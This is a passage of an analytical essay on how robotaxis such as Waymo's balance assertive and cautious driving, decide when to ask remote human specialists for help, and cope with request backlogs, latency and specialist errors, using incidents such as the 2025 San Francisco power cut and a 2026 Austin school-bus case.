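A video posted in April 2018 shows a Waymo minivan trying to merge onto a freeway in Arizona. According to *Thwarted on the On-ramp* (The Truth About Cars, 2018), a gap opened beside the minivan and closed almost immediately. The minivan then drew level with a better gap further ahead, but didn't merge before the broken lane line became solid, and left the freeway by the exit. The article concludes that no driverless car will "force" a gap.

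That prediction now looks wrong. By 2025, Waymo was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive," according to Chris Ludwick, one of its product directors. He told the Wall Street Journal that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because overly passive cars become disruptive. If a delivery truck blocks the lane, for example, a Waymo car may now cross a double yellow line to get around it, as a human driver would.

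Passengers and pedestrians have noticed the change. One regular rider once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. She says Waymo's cars now go around such obstacles and sometimes pass closer than a human driver would. A pedestrian described a car that started to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. Together with Ludwick's explanation, these accounts make it clear that the firmer style is deliberate, but they can't show whether the cars have become less safe.

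One argument against too much caution is that other drivers can exploit it. If the robotaxi always waits, a driver with the payoffs from the game of chicken gains 1 by going and loses 1 by waiting, so the driver should always go. Drivers who learn how one Waymo car behaves can expect the same from the others, because the cars run similar software. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* argues similarly that pedestrians have reason to exploit a car that avoids conflict whenever they gain more than they lose by breaking social rules. Disapproval from bystanders or the risk of a penalty may discourage them, and some people will be polite anyway.

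Caution may also confuse the drivers behind. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of California incidents, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of crashes. But the figure doesn't show that self-driving cars are rear-ended more often than other cars, because a car that rarely hits anyone will have a high share of rear-end collisions even if few drivers run into it. The argument that caution leads to rear-end crashes looks weak for Waymo today, given the low rate of such crashes in the later IIHS study.

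The stronger argument for caution is that a robotaxi can correct an unnecessary wait but not a collision. According to MIT CSAIL's *Predicting people's driving personalities*, which covers research by Schwarting and colleagues, cautious driving reduces the chance of fatal crashes even though it creates bottlenecks. A merging car also normally has to give way, so a robotaxi that guesses wrong may cause a crash and be at fault for it.

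Reasonable people can disagree about when a robotaxi should wait and when it should go. The blog post *Waymo unmanned vehicle has debatable encounter with erratic videographer* (brad, 2019) discusses a video of an empty Waymo minivan at an intersection. The person filming drove up beside the minivan in the oncoming lane and stopped. The minivan then pulled forward and turned left in front of the other car. Everything happened slowly, and nobody was in danger.

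The blogger thought the minivan should have waited a few more seconds. A car that stops at an intersection usually sets off again soon, and this driver had already behaved strangely by pulling up on the wrong side of the road. A commenter replied that a longer pause would have been more dangerous, because it would have suggested the minivan was giving up its turn. Another pointed out that a driver starting from rest would have had time to react.

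The commenters have a good point about pausing, but the blogger's view fits the van example better. According to the commenter who defended the minivan, it had priority in the 2019 case, whereas the robotaxi beside the van does not. The van's driver has also given an unclear signal, so the robotaxi has reason to look for more evidence before moving into the van's path.

A robotaxi can be assertive without accepting more risk. If the driver beside the van stays still while the robotaxi edges forward, the probability that the driver is about to go is 0.008. The robotaxi should then merge promptly, because hesitating gives the driver time to change their mind. Engineers can also make the robotaxi seem more confident by making it quicker to notice a gap and clearer in its movements, without requiring it to merge on weaker evidence.

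Making the planner impatient is more dangerous. A designer might increase the penalty for waiting as a standoff continues, since more people get stuck behind the two cars. If the payoff when both wait falls from −1 to −10, the threshold for going rises from 0.020 to 0.10. The planner would then accept almost a one in ten chance of a collision simply because time had passed. A long delay doesn't make the gap any safer, but it is a good reason to try something else, such as backing up or choosing another route.

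In the van example, the driver creeps forward. The probability that they are about to go is now 0.22, too high even for the impatient planner, so the robotaxi stops edging forward and waits. If the driver continues past the van, the robotaxi can look for a gap behind them. If they stop again after a metre or two, both lanes are still blocked, and the ADS may need to ask a remote specialist for advice.

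## When the car asks a human for help

At most companies, a remote specialist learns that a robotaxi is having trouble only when its automated driving system (ADS) requests help, so the software needs rules for when to request it. Without a request, the car might wait behind a parked van until the van's owner came back. But requesting help at every hesitation would delay passengers, and a fleet would need a very large staff to respond.

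### What can trigger a request

There are four likely triggers for a request for help. A timer could send a request after, say, 30 seconds without progress. The planner could send one when every path it has generated breaks a traffic rule or carries too much risk. The ADS could send one when it has low confidence in its reading of the scene, for example when it can't tell which of two lanes is closed. Engineers could also write a rule that certain situations always need human confirmation, however confident the ADS is.

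Companies have disclosed examples of what prompts a vehicle to ask for help, but no thresholds. Most of the public detail comes from letters that seven companies sent in February and March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about their remote staff. The letters mostly describe requests prompted by uncertainty about the scene. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example for Aurora's driverless lorries. When a car from Motional, a robotaxi developer, meets unfamiliar traffic controls at a pickup area, it stops and sends the remote staff a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that reaches an odd arrangement of cones and asks which lane they are meant to close.

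In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, a category that would probably include the van. That share is now about 6%, a drop Motional attributes to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance. These are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show whether the cars ask for help less often overall.

May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, uses something closer to a fixed rule, under which its staff can approve a manoeuvre outside the car's "pre-approved driving behavior". At Tesla, a passenger can also request help.

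The timer is the least documented of the four triggers. California regulators count "stoppage events", which Waymo (2026) describes in a filing as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the car can't proceed without outside assistance. But this threshold is for reporting, and a car may ask for help long before two minutes.

Technical definitions suggest that a car should ask for help quite late. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes SAE's definition, under which remote assistance begins when the automated driving system "encounters a situation it cannot manage". An industry guideline described by Tandon and colleagues places it later still, after the car has entered a minimal risk condition. *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out a similar order, in which the car stops and a remote person then finds out why before returning it to traffic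 or arranging its removal.

Waymo's cars ask for help earlier. In its letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that the ADS may send a request about an ambiguous situation "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". A good reason to ask early is that a situation the ADS can't manage may already be dangerous, according to the teleoperation paper. A car that asks while it still has several safe options can also use the answer to avoid stopping.

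### How readily the car should ask

If a car asks for help more readily, a specialist can catch more of its mistakes, but each additional mistake takes more requests to find. In the invented example below, a fleet meets 100,000 slightly unusual scenes a day. The cars' confidence figures are accurate, so when a car is 80% confident in its reading of a scene, it is wrong 20% of the time.

| Confidence in the reading | Scenes a day | Wrong readings | Requests per error caught |
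|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 400 | 5 |
| 98% | 8,000 | 160 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 90,000 | 90 | 1,000 |

Suppose specialists always answer correctly and take 30 seconds per request. If the cars asked for help only when they were 80% confident, specialists would catch 400 of the 650 errors with about 17 hours of work a day. If the cars also asked when they were 98% confident, specialists would catch another 160 errors with 67 more hours of work a day. Catching the last 90 errors would take another 750 hours a day.

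Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be, so the car should not use the same confidence threshold in every situation. If the car misreads a freeway closure, it could end up among road workers, so it makes sense to ask even at 98% confidence, provided the car can ask early enough. If a mistake would only send the passenger on a two-minute detour, asking at 98% confidence would take 25 minutes of specialists' time to save the passenger two minutes.

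Real confidence figures are also less reliable than those in the table. A car that assigns high confidence to a wrong decision sends no request for help, which may be what happened with the cars in the closed freeway lanes. There may also be no one watching such a car. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) notes that remote monitoring is not mandatory while a vehicle operates within its operational design domain.

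Waymo says that its ADS resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before a specialist replies, and presents this as a sign of how little its cars depend on people. A low threshold for requesting help would produce the same result. For example, a car might send a request as soon as it slows down for a lorry that moves ten seconds later. Such early requests waste a specialist's attention unless the ADS withdraws them in time.

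Outsiders can't tell how well the companies have balanced these drawbacks. None of the seven told Markey how often its remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen over time, but it treats the figures as trade secrets.

### What the car does while it waits

The automated driving system keeps running while it waits for help, so it may find a solution before the answer arrives. A Waymo car may keep driving in the meantime, or stop if that is the safest option. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they request help.

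Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the specialist needs to look at the scene. Some problems take far longer to resolve. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that several Zoox robotaxis got stuck in an area of Las Vegas blocked by police activity, and that freeing them took about 10 minutes even with remote help.

The car also needs a fallback in case nobody answers. If nobody responds to one of Aurora's lorries, it carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Several robotaxi companies say their cars respond similarly to a lost connection, by finding a safe place and stopping.

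A backlog is harder to handle than a lost connection. When the connection fails, the ADS can detect that no answer is coming and look for somewhere to pull over. When the specialists are busy, the answer may take two seconds or ten minutes. Without a time limit or an estimate of the delay, the car has no obvious point at which to stop waiting.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that what a car does during this wait should affect its automation level. He considers a system properly Level 4 if it continues safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but arguably Level 3 if it pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not. The Level 3 label fits awkwardly, since nobody sits in the driver's seat to take over. But his underlying point is sound, because a car that blocks traffic until somebody answers has not dealt with the situation by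 itself, even if the ADS has remained in control throughout.

### The request from behind the van

The driver beside the van has crept forward a metre and stopped again, so both cars are standing still. It isn't safe to merge yet, and the driver's car now partly blocks the space the robotaxi would need. After 20 seconds without progress (a limit invented for this example), the ADS sends a request to a remote specialist.

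The request could include the view from the cameras, the positions of the van and the other car, and the manoeuvres the planner has considered (merging, waiting, or backing up to take another route). The robotaxi stays behind the van with its indicator on while it waits for a reply. If the other car moves past and leaves a gap, the robotaxi can merge and withdraw the request. If a cyclist appears between the cars, the ADS has to respond to her whether or not a specialist has seen her.

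Because a human's answer takes time to arrive, it would be sensible for the car to ask about things that change slowly, such as whether a van will stay where it is and which routes the car could take. The answer about the van will probably still be right after a minute. The car would keep judging for itself whether another driver is letting it in, since an answer based on that driver's movements may be out of date after five seconds.

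Standoffs like this can last two minutes or more. In its filing, Waymo gives "a congested merge" as an example of the routine conditions that cause stops of that length. The filing concerned a day when specialists received far more requests than they could answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a specialist to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

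According to the filing, some signals had failed by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for help began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers took longer. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some stood at the intersections. Fortune (2025) describes others that stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

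Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first failures. Darkness may have made the intersections harder to judge, since the sun sets in San Francisco shortly before 5 p.m. at that time of year. Heavier evening traffic is an equally plausible reason.

Before Waymo published its account, Smith had suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the specialists proposed, or that the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's description of a backlog supports overload as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out lost connections, since Axios reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks.

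### How many cars stopped

At a conference with regulators on 9 January, Waymo declined to disclose the number of stops, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. It gave the number in the filing three weeks later. In total, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of nearly two per car.

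The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. If only 829 were in the area, that figure can't be a count of vehicles and almost certainly counts stops. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* correctly reports nearly 1,600 stoppages.

The figures agree better on how many cars people had to move. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals, two of them by first responders. According to Waymo's filing, more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves at most 63 manual retrievals, so the number is probably exactly 63.

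The count of 1,593 stops overstates the trouble at dark signals. It includes stops for heavy traffic and erratic drivers, and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. But the count of 7,000 successful crossings may overstate how well the cars did, because a car that waited ten minutes for an answer before crossing could count as a success. The time the cars spent obstructing traffic would be a more useful measure, but Waymo declined to give that figure to the city's supervisors at a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA.

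### How the queue grows

A queue can grow quickly even when the staff can handle most of the requests. Suppose 70 specialists are on duty, the number Waymo gives in *Advice, not control* (2026), and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can handle 140 requests a minute. On a quiet day with 100 requests a minute, a specialist is nearly always free when a car needs help.

If requests rise to 200 a minute and the staff can answer 140, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the last of them will take about 4.3 minutes (600 / 140) to reach. A car that needs a five-second check may therefore block an intersection for more than four minutes, even though the staff can answer requests at 70% of the rate they arrive.

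The delay also continues after the surge ends. If the rate falls back to 100 requests a minute, the specialists shorten the queue by only 40 a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it.

Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. The table keeps 70 specialists on duty throughout.

| Conditions | Cleared per minute | Waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the last request |
|---|---|---|---|
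| 200 requests a minute, 30 seconds each | 140 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| The same, but each takes 45 seconds | 93 | 1,067 | 11.4 minutes |
| The same, but only half the specialists may answer | 70 | 1,300 | 18.6 minutes |
| 140 requests a minute, 30 seconds each | 140 | 0 | None |

The longer handling time is plausible, because a crowded intersection without lights takes longer to assess than an ordinary one. The smaller pool of agents is also plausible, because Waymo sends each request only to an agent certified for that type. Some of the staff may therefore be unable to help with a sudden surge of one type.

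All these rates are invented, and the real ones are not public. The calculation also assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In practice, they would slow down, because a car stopped at one dark signal to wait for an answer isn't approaching the next one. The queue would level off, but only once a large part of the fleet was stopped.

### More staff or fewer requests

With 200 requests a minute, a company would need 100 specialists to keep up, 43% more than the 70 in the example. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. The backup staff would have to be trained beforehand, because training takes about 60 days at Motional and the surge in San Francisco lasted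 less than an hour before Waymo suspended its service.

A company can also reduce the number of cars that need help. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. This works best if the company acts early, since cars already on the street still have to cross the intersections to reach a depot. Waymo has set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, which should give it more time to respond.

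The other approach is to change what triggers a request. In the example, the queue stops growing without additional staff if the cars send 30% fewer requests. Waymo can now tell its cars that a region has lost power, so they ask for confirmation less often at dark traffic signals. Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, told a federal safety forum that the company had learned to identify where and when a car should "trust its opinion and proceed" without an answer. The car then treats the intersection as a four-way stop and yields to other traffic as usual.

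This change seems reasonable, because the confirmations had become more harmful than the errors they were meant to prevent. A second opinion is useful when one traffic light is dark, since the ADS may have misread the scene, but repeated confirmation from specialists adds very little when every light in the district is dark and the explanation is obvious.

But the change removes a human check when intersections are unusually difficult. According to Waymo, police had to direct traffic by hand during the power cut. A car that treats an intersection as a four-way stop has to notice an officer giving different orders and keep following them, which the Waymo car in the May 2026 crash failed to do. It would be safer to let the cars proceed without a specialist's answer only where they detect nobody directing traffic, and to keep the specialists free for the intersections where somebody is.

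### When robotaxis block one another

Reducing the number of help requests doesn't solve every part of the problem. Smith observed that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. He objects that the industry tends to treat each car as independent, even when it asks for help, although the cars may have to move in a particular order.

Suppose five robotaxis are lined up at a traffic light that is out, and each has sent a request for help. If a specialist answers the third car first, it still can't move because two others are in front of it. By the time they have gone, the traffic at the intersection has changed, and the third car may need to send another request. The specialist has spent 30 seconds without getting any car moving, while the cars at the back of the line may have begun to block the intersection behind them.

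A system that recognized that the five requests were related could send the first car's request to a specialist and hold the others back. If the specialist answered only that the signal had no power, the system could share that answer with all five cars, and each would then need to judge only whether the way was clear. The specialist could also start with the line of cars that was blocking a bus or a fire engine, even if another line had waited longer.

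Waymo told the supervisors in March that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA. Whether this meets Smith's objection depends on how the system ranks those problems. If it scores each car separately, even by urgency, it could still send a specialist to the third car in the line before the first.

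## What the remote specialist sees, answers and gets wrong

When a specialist becomes free, Waymo's system connects them to the robotaxi behind the van. They have probably just finished helping another car, perhaps in another city, and know nothing about this street. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the exchange typically takes only seconds, and the specialist then returns to a pool to wait for the next request. During the exchange, the specialist has to understand the scene and choose an answer, and the ADS has to decide whether to act on it.

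### What appears on the screen

Waymo gives its specialists live video from the car's exterior cameras, a way to rewind it, and a 3D picture of what the car perceives. Rewinding helps because the specialist joins after the situation has begun. If the robotaxi has already waited behind a stopped van for 20 seconds, the specialist may have missed the van's driver locking the door and walking away, which is the best evidence that the van will stay.

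The 3D picture shows the objects that the ADS has detected and where it has placed them. By comparing this picture with the video, the specialist may see why a car is stuck. For example, if the 3D picture shows a pedestrian where the video shows a life-size cardboard figure outside a shop, the specialist can tell that the car is waiting for the figure to cross.

The specialist has to check the 3D picture against the video, because an object that the ADS has missed will also be missing from the picture. A specialist who relies on the picture alone may confirm the car's mistake. The video is closer to an independent check, but the cameras have blind spots. If a van hides a pedestrian from them, the specialist can't see that pedestrian either.

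Distant details are hard to make out on video. A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 90-degree view has about 21 pixels per degree. At that resolution, a hand 10 centimetres wide is about 41 pixels across at 3 metres but only four at 30 metres, and compressing the video for a mobile network can blur it further. A driver beside the robotaxi is close enough for the specialist to see their hand well, unless the driver's window reflects the sky.

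Zoox's tool also lets its staff hear the audio the ADS receives and see its next planned move. The audio could help when an officer is shouting instructions. Seeing the planned move could help a specialist notice a bad plan, even if the car requested help with something else.

### From confirming a fact to proposing a path

Waymo's specialists and cars communicate mainly through questions and answers. In the simplest case, a specialist confirms a fact, such as which lane a row of cones is meant to close. The answer changes the car's estimate of the situation, but the planner still chooses the path. A specialist can also mark a lane as closed, which removes it from the planner's options.

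A request to use a particular lane goes further, because the specialist chooses where the car should go and the planner determines when and how to get there. In the most complex situations, the specialist can propose a path, for example around an obstacle. The ADS checks the proposal against its own view of the road and may delay or reject it.

This order reflects how much the specialist decides, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm a mistake can do. If a proposed path runs into a bollard, the ADS will probably detect the bollard and reject the path. But if a specialist wrongly confirms that a road is open, the car may drive into roadworks without detecting any conflict.

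Fixed questions are quick to answer, and the software doesn't have to interpret a hastily typed sentence. But a narrow question can leave out what matters most. If the only question is whether the left lane is open, the answer "yes" leaves out that a worker is about to step into it. A good tool would let the specialist add a warning or reply that they can't tell.

Remote specialists sometimes do more than answer questions. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes what happened after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January, causing minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

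Waymo told Markey that it designed its cars to pull over after a collision, with or without a person's confirmation. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car in Santa Monica moved to the kerb only after the agent gave directions. Staying still at first was probably right, because the girl had fallen close to the car. A person is also better than today's software at judging whether anyone needs an ambulance.

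### The answer to the robotaxi behind the van

The robotaxi sends the specialist a query about whether the van will stay where it is. The specialist rewinds the video and looks for the van's driver. The raised hand is hardly easier to interpret on replay, because the driver lifts it for about a second and the camera angle doesn't show whom they are looking at.

Suppose the footage shows the van's driver carrying a parcel into a building, and the specialist answers that the van is staying. The ADS can then rule out waiting for the van to leave and keep looking for a way round it. The answer doesn't give the robotaxi priority, so before merging it must still predict with near certainty that the driver beside it will stay put. If the standoff continued, the specialist could propose backing up a few metres to make more room.

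If the van's driver has returned and started the engine, the specialist would answer that the van is about to leave. The robotaxi should then cancel the lane change and switch off its indicator, so the driver in the next lane can see that it no longer needs the space.

That driver may move before either answer arrives. If the driver sets off just as the specialist suggests merging, the ADS has to reject or delay the suggestion, because the gap the specialist saw is closing.

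In this case, the driver gets tired of waiting and drives past the van while the specialist is still watching the recording. No other car is close behind, and the ADS detects the gap, moves into the next lane, passes the van and returns to its own lane. It withdraws the request, and the specialist moves on to another car without answering.

### What other companies let their specialists do

In letters to Markey in 2026, six of seven companies said they limit their remote staff to advice, with one small exception at Waymo. The seventh, Tesla, also allows remote driving.

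| Company | What its remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, or tell it to move or stop |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Waymo | Answer questions, request a lane or propose a path; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to roll onto a shoulder |
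| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short distance, and drive it at up to 10 mph |

Remote staff can give detailed advice. Motional says that if traffic blocks a pickup area, its staff may suggest two lane changes in a row so that the car can get through on the outside. The ADS makes each change only if it finds that it can do so safely.

Zoox calls its specialists tacticians and the service TeleGuidance. Its letter to Markey describes TeleGuidance as monitoring the fleet, whereas Waymo says its agents don't monitor cars between requests. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Zoox adds that tacticians are not "in the loop" until a car requests help. It is unclear whether a tactician would notice a car making a mistake without requesting help.

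Tesla's remote staff can lock the doors, restart systems, change the destination, and move the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. If nothing else works, they may take direct control. The company says it does this only rarely, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

One passage in Tesla's letter permits a takeover at 2 mph or less, but another requires the car to be stationary. Either way, the ADS must grant access, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla also checks the connection quality and the car's condition before accepting commands. The checks it lists don't include automatic braking for obstacles, but it gives these only as examples.

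There is a good case for Tesla's approach. Advice is useless if the planner can't find a path and rejects every suggestion, but a few metres of slow remote driving could clear a blocked lane. The drawback is that a person watching video then has to notice any cyclist. Six companies avoid that risk, but their cars may wait longer for someone to arrive as a result.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained staff member can prompt it to roll forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. The staff member effectively chooses the movement and its direction, though Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving. The company said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. The Straits Times reports that Waymo has stopped driving on American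 freeways, so the tool now has even less use.

Waymo also contrasts itself with American and Chinese companies that it says use remote driving. This is weak evidence of what the Chinese operators do, because Waymo is a competitor and was writing a letter about its own safety. Waymo also doesn't indicate in that remark how often they use remote driving.

### Why delay matters less for advice

Several companies gave Senator Edward J. Markey figures for latency, the time data takes to travel between the car and the remote specialist. Aurora and Tesla gave none. The table combines figures from the companies' letters with those in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Markey's office that followed.

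| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the specialist, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

The figures are only roughly comparable, since some are medians and others are averages or ranges. A single number can also mislead. In Motional's figures, video takes longer to reach the specialist than the reply takes to return, probably because video from several cameras is much more data than a short reply.

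A remote driver sees a pedestrian late, and the command to brake then reaches the car late. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car travels an extra 5.6 metres at 25 mph before it begins to brake, on top of the distance it covers while the driver reacts. The extra distance is 2.2 metres at 10 mph and 45 centimetres at 2 mph. Tesla's speed limit looks sensible given these distances, although Tesla's own delay could be longer or shorter.

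Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation: the holy grail to solve problems of automated driving?*, as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It would be wrong to apply that limit to remote assistance, where the specialist only advises the car. The office notes that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

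When a specialist gives a robotaxi advice, most of the delay is the time the specialist takes to respond. Suppose the specialist needs four seconds to look at the scene and answer, and signals take 250 milliseconds each way. The answer then arrives after 4.5 seconds. Moving the work to a centre with a delay of 150 milliseconds each way would cut that to 4.3 seconds, or by about 4%.

In the example of the driver beside the van, a car that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared moves about 6 centimetres in a quarter of a second and 16 metres in four seconds. The network delay hardly changes the scene, but the specialist's thinking time can make the answer useless.

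In a February letter, Senator Edward J. Markey's office warned that what a specialist sees and hears may already be out of date. Waymo says it doesn't use remote assistance to avoid collisions, and a specialist who takes seconds to answer couldn't do so in time even over an instant connection. The later report argues that every millisecond counts when a car is suddenly in danger and needs guidance, but that would be true only if the cars waited for a person to tell them to brake.

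Markey's office also argues that companies whose cars pull over when they lose their connection are admitting that the cars depend on timely information from a person. Motional says it stops its cars out of caution and to keep track of its fleet. Both can be partly right. A car may be able to drive on safely without a connection, but nobody could help it if it then met a problem it couldn't solve.

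Delay still matters when the advice is about something that changes quickly. A specialist might correctly report that a bus has switched off its red lights just before the bus driver switches them on again. Delay matters more if the car is moving, because the car may already have passed the place the specialist was looking at.

An unstable connection is worse than one with a constant delay. A specialist can allow for video that is always a quarter of a second old, but may not notice when the video freezes. Worst-case delay figures are therefore more useful than averages, but only May Mobility's and Zoox's are public. Waymo tells its staff to escalate when the delay is significant.

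May Mobility's system also blocks expired commands. The company doesn't describe the time limits, but a simple version could timestamp each approval. If an approval were valid for two seconds, the vehicle would discard it if it arrived three seconds after the specialist gave it. A short limit suits an approval to cross a lane, while information that a road is closed can remain valid for much longer.

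### Judging a street in a few seconds

There is little public evidence on how well specialists do this job. Neumeier's study concerns people who drive a car remotely rather than answer questions about it. A useful experiment would show specialists recorded scenes for different lengths of time, ask them the questions that cars send, and count the errors. The companies have the data to do something similar, since they record the sessions and already use past events for training. Waymo measures whether its agents answer correctly and how long they take, and Motional measures how often and how quickly its staff successfully complete an assistance, but neither publishes the results.

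Switching between cars is probably the hardest part. In the previous section's invented example of an ordinary day, 70 specialists shared 100 requests a minute, so each specialist received one about every 42 seconds. Each request may come from a different street, so what a specialist learns about one junction is of little use for the next.

A specialist who joins for five seconds would have to find out from the recording that the car had passed three police cars on the previous block, which someone watching the whole trip would already know. But people who watch continuously lose concentration when nothing happens for hours. Waymo's system avoids that by giving each specialist a short task, and specialists can log out for a break without leaving a car unattended.

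Shift lengths and breaks for remote staff vary by company. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks, according to Interiano. Tesla's do about 7.5 hours of active work. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes, for a total of 80 minutes of breaks a day, including lunch. Aurora's longer shifts aren't necessarily more tiring, because a lorry on a freeway may need help less often than a car in a city.

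Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which makes sense because the job involves reading traffic lights on a screen and matching flat video to a 3D picture. Its trainees practise on playbacks of real events. May Mobility turns sessions that its staff handled badly into simulations for others to practise on.

Measuring speed gives staff a reason to hurry, which might lead them to skip rewinding the video. Waymo counters this by withdrawing an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requiring more training. That gives staff a strong reason to be careful, but it might also discourage them from reporting errors nobody else has noticed. Aurora's policy of not punishing people who report safety concerns seems better suited to finding such errors.

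At 100 requests a minute, specialists who got only one answer in 10,000 wrong would still make about 14 mistakes a day. Most would probably do no harm, since the ADS often solves the problem before the answer arrives.

A specialist's mistake can also affect later drives if software learns from it. Motional says path plans that a person has reviewed can become training data, so that its cars need less help in future. This is sensible, but if nobody checks the answers again, the software could repeat a mistake across a fleet.

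### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin. A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next.

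The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three others then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, this time in the same direction as the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No." The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

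The car had stopped lawfully before it requested help, and the agent's wrong answer turned that stop into a violation. Waymo had finished a software fix two months earlier that prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. But a car can apply that priority only while it treats the bus's signals as active, and the agent's answer probably made it stop doing so.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and nobody has explained publicly why the agent answered "No". A flashing light is dark part of the time, so it may have looked off if the agent saw a still picture or jerky video. The three vehicles that passed the bus drove between it and the Waymo car, and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The agent may also have seen other drivers go past and assumed that the bus wasn't showing its signals.

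The question combined two facts, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. If the question had been whether the stop arm was out, the agent would have known where to look. Separate questions would also help investigators find out what the agent misread.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. Neither explanation seems likely. Waymo's staff who don't need an American licence work abroad, and this agent was in Michigan. A normal delay of 150 milliseconds can't explain the error either, because the bus had been showing its signals long enough for the Waymo car to stop and four other vehicles to pass. For the connection to be the cause, the video would have to have been frozen or several seconds old.

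One case can't show how often specialists are wrong. Markey asked all seven companies about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla did not address the question in its reply. Zoox pointed to its crash reports, which would not normally cover an incident without a crash, like the one in Austin. The Austin case became public partly because the school bus had its own cameras.

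### The cones in Arizona

A specialist's wrong answer can also leave a car stuck. In May 2021, a Waymo minivan in Chandler, Arizona, stopped when it was due to turn right onto a road where cones closed off a lane. Its passenger was Joel Johnson, who often filmed his rides. Waymo said afterwards that the car had contacted a remote specialist for help, and that the specialist's incorrect guidance had made it harder for the car to resume its route.

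The car in Austin moved when it should have stayed still, while the minivan had trouble moving at all. A safety check can reject a dangerous path, but it is unlikely to catch the kind of advice the minivan got, because a car that stays put or takes a cautious path seldom seems about to hit anything. The check also can't turn bad advice into a good route.

The minivan's software is now more than five years old, so the case is weak evidence of how today's cars respond to cones. The specialist's task has changed less. Specialists still have to work out from video which side of a row of cones is open, and they may get it wrong.

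### What the car can check for itself

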